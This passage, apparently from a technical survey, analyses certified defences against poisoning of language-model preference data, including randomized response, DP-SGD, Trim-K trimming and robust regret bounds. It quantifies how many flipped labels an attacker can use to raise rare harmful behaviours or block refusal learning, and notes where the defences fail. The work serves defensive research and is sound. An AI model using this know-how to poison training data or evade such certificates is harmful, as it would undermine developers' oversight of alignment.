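The guarantee from randomized response covers only false labels. If an attacker inserts a pair, the certificate compares the result with training on the same pair with an honest label, so it doesn't limit the damage done by the pair's text.

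### What the noise leaves of 160,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 160,000 preference labels, about as many as HH-RLHF, and wants to ensure that nine corrupted labels raise expected harm at most tenfold. This requires e^(9ε) = 10, or ε ≈ 0.26, which means flipping 43.6 percent of the labels. If raters prefer one answer 73 percent of the time, the labels favor it only 52.9 percent of the time after flipping.

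Wu and colleagues give a formula for how much information survives. After randomized response, n labels are worth about

n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

clean ones. For ε ≈ 0.26, the squared factor is 0.016, so the 160,000 labels are worth about 2,600. Keeping the information of 160,000 clean labels would take roughly 10 million noisy ones.

If the attacker corrupts 1 percent of the labels, or 1,600, the same rule requires ε = 0.0014. All 160,000 labels together then carry less than a tenth as much information as one clean label. Even if they all concerned the same question, a 73 percent preference would appear as 50.02 percent in the noisy data, and the margin above 50 percent would be about an eighth of the sampling error.

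The factor e^(kε) is pessimistic, because it assumes that the random flips favor the attacker on all k labels. A tighter calculation uses the average. Flipping a true label exchanges the probabilities of its two recorded values, and the KL divergence between the two cases is ε · tanh(ε/2), where tanh(ε/2) is another way of writing (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The noise is independent for each label, so for k corruptions

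KL(corrupted noisy dataset ‖ clean noisy dataset) = k · ε · tanh(ε/2).

Training can't increase this divergence, so the divergence also limits how far the attacker can shift the distribution of trained models. The table compares the tenfold limit with a limit of 1 nat.

| Corrupted labels | ε for a factor of 10 | Clean labels' worth | ε for 1 nat | Clean labels' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.006%) | 0.26 | 2,600 | 0.48 | 8,700 |
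| 250 (0.16%) | 0.009 | 3 | 0.09 | 320 |
| 1,600 (1%) | 0.0014 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 50 |

*Own calculation for 160,000 labels.*

The limit of 1 nat leaves more information but gives a weaker guarantee. By the event-probability bound, an outcome that clean data would produce in one training run out of 1,000 could occur in up to 22 percent of runs. With 1,600 corruptions, the combined effect of so many small random flips is close to normally distributed, and an almost exact calculation using this lowers the figure to about 5 percent. Under the tenfold limit, the same outcome could occur in at most 1 percent of runs.

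When the attacker corrupts a fixed fraction α of the dataset, the 1-nat limit leaves about 1/(2α) labels' worth of information, regardless of the dataset's size. If α is 1 percent, that is about 50 labels. Voting over separate shards has the same limit, 1/(2α) pairs per shard. The two limits match only because we chose 1 nat, but in both methods the usable information is inversely proportional to the corrupted fraction.

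### Comparison with privacy from sampling

Zhang and colleagues get privacy from sampling a KL-regularized model without any loss of quality, but their bound is useful only for a linear reward with few features, good coverage and exact training. Randomized response needs none of these conditions. With ε = 0.26, nine flipped labels can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of about 10, even if the model is a large neural network.

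The two guarantees also bound different probabilities. In the KL-regularized case, the training data determines the policy, and the bound limits how much corruption can change the probability of each response. With added noise, the policy is random. Suppose clean data gives a misbehavior rate of one in a million responses, averaged over training runs. If corruption can raise that rate by at most a factor of 10, the average can reach one in 100,000. This could mean that every model misbehaves at that rate, or that one training run in 100,000 produces a model that always misbehaves.

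### Noisy gradient training

A developer can extend protection from labels to whole records by adding noise during training. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch, which is the change that record alone would make to the model's parameters. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit to cap each record's influence, then sums the gradients. It adds Gaussian noise to the sum for every parameter, which masks the influence that remains. This protects against inserted pairs and altered text or images as well as flipped labels.

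The guarantee is of the weaker (ε, δ) kind. Ma and colleagues extend their theorem to this case when harm has a maximum, H. The limit on expected harm becomes

e^(kε) · (expected harm on clean data) + H · δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.26, nine corruptions and δ = 0.00001, the extra term is only 0.0003 · H.

Training with this noise is difficult because the model has so many parameters. If the noise on each of 3 billion parameters has a standard deviation equal to the length limit, the total noise is about 55,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single record can contribute, and about 850 times as long as the largest total from a batch of 64. Most of the noise points in directions that don't matter for the task, but the training signal is still weak by comparison.

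Jiang and colleagues ran DPO with DP-SGD on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using HH-RLHF and ε = 16. The DPO loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, compared with 0.62 after ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the model trained with DP-SGD favored the raters' preferred response 55 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent after ordinary DPO and 50 percent by chance. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record. The certificate at ε = 16 is too weak to be useful, since it allows a single corrupted record to multiply the expected harm by up to nearly 9 million.

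Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, found a similar result on a different task. They trained models to predict a population's typical answers to questions from the World Values Survey. Their lowest average error under DP-SGD was 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1 and required an ε of about 513. The error without privacy was 0.092. They had only 1,500 training examples, which makes private training harder, but Jiang and colleagues still saw very little learning with about a hundred times as many.

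### Noise before or after the attack

The certificate holds only if every corrupted label passes through the noise. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares an attacker who corrupts labels before randomized response with one who corrupts them afterward. The attacker can inspect the dataset before choosing which labels to change, up to a fraction α of them.

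The order matters because the learner has to correct for the noise. Randomized response shrinks every preference toward 50 percent, and the learner undoes this by scaling it up by

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is about 7.9 at ε = 0.26. Suppose an attacker wants to weaken the 73 percent preference by flipping labels equal to 1 percent of those on the question. Before the noise, this lowers the true share to 72 percent, and the corrected estimate is also 72 percent on average. After the noise, it lowers the recorded share from 52.9 to 51.9 percent, and the correction turns this into an estimate of 65 percent. Reversing the majority takes flips on more than 23 percent of the labels before the noise, but only about 3 percent after it.

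The same factor appears in bounds on how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below a good policy's. Each bound has a sampling term proportional to c(ε)/√n, where n is the number of labels, and a corruption term that doesn't shrink with more data.

| Analysis | Attacker | Corruption before noise | Corruption after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, linear rewards | Chooses which labels to change | √α | c(ε) · √α |
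| The same, with data covering every direction | Chooses which labels to change | α | c(ε) · α |
| Weng and colleagues, general policies | Corrupts each label with probability α | α | c(ε) · α |

*Corruption terms only, without constants and factors for coverage and reward range.*

Weng and colleagues improved on the analysis in *SquareχPO* (2025), whose corruption terms were √α and √(c(ε) · α). When 1 percent of labels are corrupted before the noise is added, their analysis lowers the corruption term from 0.1 to 0.01. They also show that the new terms are the best possible, apart from factors for coverage. But they assume the attacker can't choose which labels to corrupt, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who concentrates false labels on one topic.

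Zhou and colleagues' bound does cover such an attacker, but only for average performance, and its hidden factors are large. With rewards between −1 and 1, ten features and a coverage coefficient of 1, corrupting 1 percent of the labels before the noise is added gives a corruption term of at least 1.6 times an unstated constant, compared with a largest possible shortfall of 2.

The e^(kε) limit doesn't apply to an attacker who writes labels after the noise is added, since privacy restricts only the influence of what goes into the noise step. In local differential privacy, each rater's own device flips the labels before sending them, so raters don't have to trust the developer. A malicious rater can skip this step and send any label. In central differential privacy, a trusted developer collects the raw labels and adds the noise, so raters can corrupt labels only before the noise is added, as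 *SquareχPO* notes. A poisoning certificate requires someone trustworthy to add the noise after the last point at which an attacker could change the labels. If a supplier flips labels before delivery and an attacker then edits the files, the certificate doesn't apply.

The correction may also explain why rDPO, the DPO variant for noisy labels, did worse than DPO in *PoisonBench*. Zhou and colleagues show that rDPO makes the same correction as their method. If nobody has added the noise that the correction assumes, the correction magnifies the attacker's flipped labels along with the honest ones.

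### The rate for KL-regularized training

Wu and colleagues work out how well KL-penalized RLHF can do when the developer sees only labels that have gone through randomized response. They measure performance by the KL-penalized objective and prove that, with high probability, the trained policy falls short of the best possible value by at most an amount of the order of

D² · e^B · log N / (β · tanh²(ε/2) · n).

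Here rewards lie between 0 and B, N is the number of reward functions the learner has to tell apart, and D² measures how poorly the data covers the best policy's responses. For ε up to about 1, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/((e^ε − 1)² · n). A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this dependence on ε and n by more than logarithmic factors, so the noise itself causes the loss of information. A developer needs about 17 times as many labels as without noise at ε = 0.5, and about 62 times as many at ε = 0.26.

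This rate is better than the 1/√n in the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, but it applies to a different objective. The KL-penalized objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a shortfall only on the order of the error's square. The shortfall also equals β · KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts, where π* is the best policy for the true reward, so the result also limits how far the trained policy is from π*.

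However, the result assumes that no labels were corrupted before the noise was added, so it has no term for the error that corrupted labels cause. The corruption terms in the table above show that more data can't remove this error. The result is also an average over prompts, which can hide a rare trigger. Protection against poisoning therefore has to come from the e^(kε) limit, and the rate describes how well the model still learns under that limit.

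Wu and colleagues prove that when a model is trained in rounds on fresh feedback, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They consider the algorithm used in this proof to require too much computation to run in practice.

### Measured losses from noisy labels

Noisy labels harm preference training much less than noisy gradients do. Jiang and colleagues tested plain randomized response and their own method, PrivDPO, on HH-RLHF. For each ε, the table shows how often the trained model favored the response that raters preferred, and the number of label flips whose effect is limited to a factor of 10.

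| Noise level | Flips certified | Clean labels' worth | Plain flipping: Qwen / Llama | PrivDPO: Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 4 | 9,600 | 58.6% / 59.0% | 59.4% / 61.1% |
| ε = 1 | 2 | 34,000 | 60.3% / 62.7% | 63.6% / 64.9% |
| No noise | 0 | 160,800 | 64.8% / 66.2% | 64.8% / 66.2% |

*Accuracies from Jiang and colleagues for models with about 3 billion parameters; certified flips and clean labels' worth are own calculations.*

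At ε = 1, PrivDPO scored only about one percentage point lower than ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's responses to ordinary DPO's in 40 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model trained. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, where it reached 65.2 percent at ε = 0.5, compared with 55.5 percent for plain flipping.

PrivDPO randomizes how each pair pushes the model. If the model is undecided about a pair, ordinary DPO pushes toward the preferred response with a strength of 0.5. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO pushes with a strength of 2.04, toward the preferred response 62 percent of the time and toward the other one 38 percent of the time, which still averages 0.5. Algebraically, this is the same update as flipping the label by randomized response and then applying the correction of Zhou and colleagues. PrivDPO's advantage in the table therefore comes from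 the correction, since the amount of noise is the same. PrivDPO draws new noise whenever it returns to a pair, so a second pass through the data doubles ε, whereas labels flipped once and stored can be reused without increasing it.

The certificates that come with these small losses cover very few flips. Four flips are 0.0025 percent of the dataset, while the successful attacks on DPO corrupted hundreds of pairs.

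An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of the performance lost to stronger protection. They used 38,821 pairs, a model with 1 billion parameters and a separate reward model. At ε = 0.5, their labels were worth about 2,300 clean ones, close to the 2,600 left from 160,000 when certifying protection against nine flips. The model's win rate was 53.8 percent before preference training. After training, it was 53.0 percent at ε = 0.1, 55.4 percent at ε = 0.5 and 60.7 percent at ε = 2. The difference at ε = 0.5 could be due to chance. Ordinary DPO reached 70.4 percent, but the results don't include their own method without noise, so part of that gap may come from the method rather than the noise.

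Qi and colleagues also tested randomized response on a set of opinion questions, comparing the model's answers with the distribution of human answers. At ε = 1, training achieved about 40 percent of the improvement it achieved without noise. At ε = 5 it achieved about 96 percent, which is unsurprising because, with four answer options, 98 percent of labels are left unchanged. However, ε = 5 also allows one corrupted label to multiply the expected harm by up to 148.

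## Guarantees from trimming and robust estimation

A developer can also drop, or give less weight to, the preference pairs that could do the most damage. This takes one training run and no added noise. Choosing the pairs is difficult because a false label looks just like an honest minority opinion.

### Trimming by fit

One approach drops the pairs that agree least with the rest of the data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that fits a reward, keeps the fraction 1 − α of pairs that are most likely under this reward, refits the reward on those pairs, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Here α is the fraction of pairs an attacker may have altered.

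*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several agents with separate preferences. If the data covers every direction in feature space, the error in the fitted weights grows almost in proportion to the corrupted fraction α. Under weaker coverage, the shortfall in performance grows with √α, which is 0.1 for 1 percent corruption. These results hold even if the attacker inspects the clean data and rewrites whole pairs. But the rates assume linear rewards and leave out constants, so they don't give a numerical bound for any particular model.

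Trimming by fit can also backfire. If an attacker controls most of the labels on a narrow topic, the honest labels there fit worst, so the method drops them first.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pair but gives each one its own noise term, which can account for a surprising label. Training adds a fixed penalty for each point of noise. The paper's formula for the noise implies that no pair's influence on training can exceed this penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, a flipped label that contradicts a three-point lead has an influence of 0.2 instead of 0.95.

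On its own, this cap exaggerates the majority view. If 73 percent of the labels on a question favor one answer, that answer's fitted lead becomes 2.5 points instead of 1, even if the attacker created that majority. The theorems of Chen and colleagues bound average performance, so they are learning guarantees.

### Trimming by possible damage

Yang and colleagues rank pairs by the damage a flipped label could do. Each pair's impact score is s = β‖v‖, the length of the gradient shift βv described earlier, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. A flip reverses v but doesn't change its length, so the developer can compute every score before training without knowing which labels are false.

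The first method, Trim-K, drops the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. K flips can then shift the average gradient by at most K · s*/(N − K), where s* is the highest remaining score and N is the original number of pairs.

Soft-Trim-K keeps these K pairs but reduces their weight. The pair ranked r gets a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so a larger τ reduces the weights less. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09 and the 48,000th has almost full weight.

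Either method also changes training when every label is honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0.2. Ten flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most 0.02. After Trim-K drops the ten high-scoring pairs, ten flips can shift it by only 0.002. But losing those pairs may itself change the gradient by up to

(K · s* + sum of the K highest scores)/N,

which is 0.022 here. The guaranteed total is 0.024, slightly worse than with no defense.

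In general, the bound on the gradient error that a developer can compute from the scores is never smaller with Trim-K or Soft-Trim-K than with ordinary DPO, because K flips can change ordinary DPO's gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. Trimming can still improve the guarantee if the dropped pairs affect the gradient less than the formula allows, but checking this requires the clean labels. It can also help by raising the curvature, which enters in the next step. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods.

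### From a gradient error to a limit on KL divergence

Let Δ be the limit on the total gradient error. Compare ordinary DPO on clean data with the defended method on attacked data, both starting from the same parameters and taking steps of size η. If e is the distance between their parameters, then after one more step

new distance ≤ (1 − ημ) · e + ηΔ.

Here μ is the curvature of the training loss. Curvature pulls the two runs together, while the gradient error pushes them apart. The distance between them never exceeds Δ/μ, however long training lasts. Without curvature, the error could add up over the steps.

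For a log-linear policy whose feature vectors have length at most 1, the KL divergence is at most half the squared distance between the parameters. This gives

KL(π_attacked ‖ π_clean) ≤ ½ · (Δ/μ)².

The bound holds for every set of at most K flips, including flips by an attacker who knows the defense. It also holds for each prompt separately, so it is just as tight when a trigger is rare.

The proof requires a log-linear policy, training that stays within a fixed radius R of the reference model's parameters, and a K that isn't an underestimate. Each pair contributes σ(z)σ(−z) to the curvature, where z is β times the gap between the pair's two log-ratios. This contribution shrinks as |z| grows, and the radius keeps μ above zero by limiting |z|.

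### The bound in numbers

In the most favorable case, every pair contributes a factor of 0.25 and the feature differences are spread evenly over d directions. If β and all the scores are 1, then μ = 1/(4d). With 1 percent flips, Δ is 0.0301.

| Labels flipped | 10 features | 384 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.7 | about 1,000 |
| 30% | about 850 | 1.2 million |

*Upper limit on KL divergence from the clean policy under Trim-K, in nats; own calculation.*

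With ten features and 1 percent flips, the bound is somewhat useful. A behavior that the clean policy shows once in 1,000 responses could rise to at most 17 percent of responses. With 384 features, the bound rules out nothing of practical interest. It would be about 120 nats even if dropping the pairs caused no bias.

The table also makes the bound look better than it is, because the factor of 0.25 applies only when z is zero. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, clean training moved the parameters about 20 units from the reference, so R must be at least 20. At that radius, a pair with a score of 1 could contribute as little as two billionths to the curvature.

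The assumption about the radius limits the KL divergence by itself. Two sets of parameters within R of the same point are at most 2R apart, so the divergence can't exceed 2R², or 800 nats for R = 20. With 384 features and equal scores of 1, the proved bound can be tighter than this limit only if the attacker flips at most 62 of 160,000 labels, and then only for R near 1.5.

### A pull toward the reference

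Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss, which pulls the parameters θ toward those of the reference model. This raises the curvature by λ but adds a bias of up to λR, because clean DPO has no such pull. The bound becomes

KL(π_attacked ‖ π_clean) ≤ ½ · ((Δ + λR)/(μ + λ))².

The fraction always lies between Δ/μ and R. When Δ/μ is very large, a stronger pull lowers the bound toward ½R², or 200 nats for R = 20. A model that stayed at the reference would also satisfy that limit, because the clean model is at most R away. The pull can therefore improve a weak guarantee only by moving it toward the guarantee for a model that learns nothing.

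### Flipping 30 percent of the labels

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The policy had 384 weights, applied to features from a small, frozen language model. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of the labels, which they call a severe stress test, and set K to the same number. They measured how far each policy was from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, averaging over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate responses each.

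The top-impact attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores. The targeted attack flipped pairs chosen to move training toward a particular policy.

| Training method | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with pull | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
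| Trim-K with pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with pull | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

*KL divergence from the clean policy in nats, as measured by Yang and colleagues; lower is better.*

Trim-K's best result, a distance of 0.018, comes from the attack that suits it most. The attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K drops, so no false labels remained. Trimming clean data with the same K also gives 0.018, so the remaining distance comes entirely from losing honest information.

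Under the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs, along with 27,768 unflipped ones. The share of false labels fell from 30 to 25 percent, but the policy was farther from the clean policy than with no defense. Most of the improvement in the lower rows comes from the pull toward the reference model, which reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced the divergence by a further 9 percent. Without any attack, the pull alone leaves the policy 0.069 nats from the clean one.

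Methods designed for other problems gave mixed results. The noise correction in rDPO did best against random flips, with a divergence of 0.010 nats from the clean policy, but reached 1.079 under the targeted attack. DR-DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that fit badly, reached 1.066 under the same attack, as might be expected if the honest pairs were the ones that fit badly. WDPO, a method for shifts in the data, had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, at 0.103. But its divergence was also 0.096 with no attack, a pattern that could arise if it learned little from the labels.

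Yang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 5 to 30 percent of the labels in three datasets of 6,000 training pairs each. These smaller attacks are closer to the poisoning experiments described earlier. Every method with the pull ended up farther from the clean policy than undefended DPO when 5 percent of the labels were attacked, but closer at 20 and 30 percent. Trim-K without the pull was never clearly better than DPO.

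They also fixed the attack at 20 percent and used the clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have, to choose the best K from a list that included zero. For the two methods without the pull, the best K was zero, meaning no trimming, in 16 of 18 runs.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks that learn their own features, because the effect of a flip in those networks changes as the parameters move. In a test with a very small network and 30 percent flips, Trim-K with the pull reached 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the pull alone, 0.213 for DPO, and 0.297 for Trim-K alone.

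### The gap between 0.018 and a million nats

For 30 percent flips and 384 features, the idealized bound is 1.2 million nats, while the measured divergence under the top-impact attack was 0.018. The real scores weren't all equal to 1, but that can't explain a gap this large.

Much of the gap comes from looseness in the proof. Trim-K's final parameters were 8.25 units from the clean ones, and the last step of the proof converts that distance to a limit of 34 nats, about 1,900 times the measured value. That step allows for responses whose features differ as much as possible in exactly the direction of the error. The real features had length 1 and could vary in 384 directions, so they varied far less in a typical direction.

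The rest of the gap may reflect attacks that nobody tried. An attacker who knows the trimming rule can work out which pairs Trim-K will drop and choose others, but none of the three attacks was designed to do this. The measurements also average over prompts, while the bound has to cover the worst prompt. A small measured divergence therefore shows that Trim-K can stop flips concentrated on high-scoring pairs. The huge bound doesn't show that a much worse attack exists, but nobody has proved a useful limit between the bound and the measured divergence for a policy with hundreds of features.

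### Certifying against errors in the reward model

Sign-certified policy optimization limits the influence of individual responses during reinforcement learning, after the reward model has been trained. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) consider a variant of GRPO. GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely, so a faulty reward model does harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average.

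If the score is a weighted sum of features, the smallest change to the weights that could move a response to the other side has length

radius = |score − average score| / ‖features − average features‖.

If a response scores 0.6 points above average and its features differ from the average by 2, its radius is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The method multiplies each response's contribution to the update by 1 − t/radius, which weakens the contribution when the radius is slightly above t and reverses it when the radius is below t. The method sets t so that a chosen share of each batch falls below it, so t is a tuning choice, not a known limit on the reward model's error.

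The certificate therefore covers errors in the weights of the reward model's last layer, not a number of corrupted labels. Converting it into a number of flipped labels requires a limit on how far each flip can move those weights. Under the earlier assumptions for linear rewards, with B = 1, full coverage, ten features and 10,000 pairs, that limit is 0.019 per flip, so a radius of 0.3 covers 15 flips. With 4,096 features, the same radius covers none. Even a valid conversion would certify only the direction in which one update pushes one response, not the finished policy.

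The method did help against ordinary errors in the reward model. Ono and colleagues report that a summarizer with 1 billion parameters achieved a 60 percent win rate against human-written summaries, compared with 21 percent for standard training. Qwen2.5 1.5B showed no gain. The KL penalty was still necessary, because at β = 0.001 response quality collapsed with or without the new method.

### Regret bounds with a corruption term

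Some theorems cover models that keep learning while false feedback arrives. They bound the regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds. Like the combined rates for privacy and corruption, these bounds have one term for chance and another for corruption.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study M sources that each label every comparison. The total error in each source's preference probabilities over T rounds is at most ω. Their algorithm's regret is of the order of

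√(T/M) + ω.

With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50. If each source's probabilities are off by 0.01 per round, ω is 100, and adding sources can't reduce it. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this term. An algorithm that treats the labels as unbiased can do much worse, with regret on the order of ω√T, which here is 10,000, or an average of one unit per round.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the attacker may flip up to C labels after seeing the honest ones. The learner gives less weight to comparisons in directions where it has little data, which limits the influence of each flip. It aims to do well on the worst fraction q of outcomes, and the corruption term in its guarantee is proportional to C/q. For the worst fifth of outcomes, this term is five times as large as for average performance, while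 the term for chance is only √5 times as large.

Regret bounds of this kind cover deliberate flips, but they limit only the total regret over many rounds of learning, not what one finished model does on one prompt. They can also be very loose. For two features, rewards between −1 and 1, 20 flips, 6,000 rounds, q = 0.2 and failure probabilities of 1 percent each, the explicit bound of Ni and Lai exceeds 100,000, although the regret can't be more than 12,000.

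In the paper's small simulations, a learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust learner. But with 80 flips, the range that the non-robust learner calculated for the true reward missed it in all ten trials, while the robust learner's range always contained it.

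## What each guarantee costs in alignment quality

All the guarantees described so far limit the effect of honest feedback as well as corrupted feedback. The resulting loss in alignment quality depends on how far good training has to move the model from the reference, and on whether a method can allow that movement without also allowing a harmful one.

### One ceiling for gain and harm

A KL budget limits how much training can raise the average reward. Pinsker's inequality states that a divergence of ε nats keeps the total variation distance, the share of probability that has moved, below √(ε/2). If all rewards lie within a range R, moving a share t of the probability changes the average reward by at most tR. It follows that

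gain in average reward ≤ R · √(ε/2).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives a bound of this form and proves the same square-root growth for unbounded rewards whose tails are about as thin as a normal distribution's. This extension matters because most reward models can output any number. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit of the same order for bounded rewards.

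The inequality limits gains in average reward as much as losses, because it depends only on how much probability moves. To use it to guarantee that corrupted feedback can't lower the average reward by more than a tenth of the reward range R, a developer must keep the KL divergence from the reference model to at most 0.02 nats. That same limit prevents honest feedback from raising the average reward by more than a tenth of R. Above 2 nats, the bound is larger than R, so it no longer restricts losses or gains.

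### Teaching a model to refuse

Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 5 percent of the time, and the developer wants it to refuse 99 percent of the time. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.9 nats.

A budget of 2.9 nats would also let an attacker raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to about 25 percent, according to the event-probability bound. The tight budget of 0.02 nats would limit that probability to about 0.3 percent, but it would let refusals rise only from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

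Under a cap on odds, teaching the same refusal requires allowing a factor of about 1,900, because the odds of refusing rise from 1:19 to 99:1. That cap lets the one-in-a-million behavior reach only about 0.19 percent. Raising the behavior to 25 percent would exceed the cap, since it multiplies the behavior's probability by 250,000, while teaching the refusal multiplies the probability of refusing by only 20. Both changes still use about 2.9 nats, because KL divergence is an average.

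Two other limits do better still.

| Kind of limit | Setting that allows 99% refusals | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million behavior |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | 2.9 nats | 25% |
| KL penalty, bounded rewards | R/β = 7.5 | 0.19% |
| Best-of-n sampling | n = 90 | 0.009% |
| KL and chi-squared penalties, bounded rewards | R/β = 27 | 0.0025% |

*Own calculation. The penalties assume exact training, and best-of-n assumes that the honest reward ranks every refusal above every other response.*

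The factor of 1,900 combines a 20-fold rise in refusals with a 95-fold fall in compliance. An attacker who controls the rewards could instead make one rare behavior 1,900 times more likely. Best-of-n sampling limits only the factor by which a response can become more likely, so the fall in compliance doesn't loosen its limit. The chi-squared penalty, which Huang and colleagues add to the KL penalty, has nearly the same effect.

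The cap on odds requires a reward model with a narrow range. At β = 0.1, R/β = 7.5 means clipping the scores to a range of 0.75 points, which corresponds to 68 percent agreement among raters. Any stronger preference then counts as if only 68 percent of raters shared it. Doubling β with the same range lowers refusals from 99 to 70 percent and the ceiling on the rare behavior from 0.19 to 0.004 percent.

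Finer distinctions raise the ceiling. Suppose the reference gives a curt refusal 4 percent of the time and a helpful one 1 percent of the time, and the developer also wants to multiply the ratio of helpful to curt refusals by ten. The factor rises to 6,700 and the ceiling to 0.67 percent. Higher reliability also raises the ceiling, even without this change in the ratio. A refusal rate of 99.9 percent raises it to 1.9 percent, and a rate of 99.999 percent raises it to 65 percent, which is worse than the 26 percent under a KL budget that allows the same rate.

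The cap also requires exact training with unclipped log-ratios, which rules out standard DPO. None of these limits protects the refusal itself. The reference model already complies 95 percent of the time, so an attacker can keep the trained model from learning to refuse without exceeding any of them.

### Measured trade-offs

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly how much reward a given divergence can yield. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective,

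gain in average reward = β · ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) ).

In the refusal example with β = 1, the two divergences are 2.9 and 4.2 nats. Their sum, 7.1, matches the gain one gets by multiplying the 7.5-point lead by the 94-point rise in the refusal rate. The paper then rewrites the gain using only the reference model's responses:

gain = average of r·e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β) − average of r.

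A developer can therefore estimate how much a given β will reduce alignment quality before training anything. Fewer than a thousand sampled responses per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β needed more. The estimate can't serve as a safety check, because a thousand samples will almost never include a one-in-a-million behavior that an attacker has given a high score.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with actual training on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond safely to prompts meant to elicit harm. In the other, a 1-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit at every divergence. DPO, GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all stayed well below it, even in the best run from an extensive search over settings.

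With these algorithms, a KL budget therefore sacrifices more reward than the theory requires, because some of the drift doesn't increase reward. Best-of-n avoids that waste but takes a lot of computation, needing almost 10,000 responses for each answer near the top of the range. At that number, its cap would let a one-in-a-million behavior occur 1 percent of the time. The comparison also measures only how efficiently each method raises the reward model's score, not how much people would like the results.

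In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the choice between PPO and their own reinforcement learning algorithm mattered much less. They varied the penalty strength for both on a summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset. The two methods earned very similar rewards at the same divergence, and the differences seemed to be mostly noise.

Changing the reference model seems to help more. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varied β on three datasets and found that using a target between the starting model and the current policy gave more reward with less regularization than using the fixed starting model. But the divergence reported for the new method combines the distances from the starting model and the current policy. A certificate needs the distance from a fixed reference, so the improvement may be smaller by that measure.

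*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a cleaner comparison. One set of runs replaced the reference with the latest model in each round, while another kept the original reference and weakened the penalty by dividing β by the round number. The two methods are equivalent at the exact optimum, but in practice replacing the reference worked better than weakening the penalty, which in turn worked better than keeping it constant. The paper explains that a new reference keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model has already proved reliable. Developers who keep the original reference to measure total drift may therefore lose some quality.

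Under a strong penalty, removing the last bad outputs can also substantially lower the average reward net of the penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer has to lower this net reward. In its test setting, penalty strengths of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, and the paper used a strength of 10 to study the trade-off. The loss can be small, however. If the optimal policy in the refusal example still complies 1 percent of the time, reducing this to 0.1 percent lowers the net reward by only about 0.007β points.

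Guarding against errors in the reward can reduce alignment quality more than guarding against drift does. In an experiment without deliberate corruption, Wang and colleagues tested a method that maximizes the reward under the worst plausible error. Its best gain, as judged by the separate reward model, was 0.79 points, about a third less than PPO achieved.

### One dataset with 9 or 1,600 corrupted pairs

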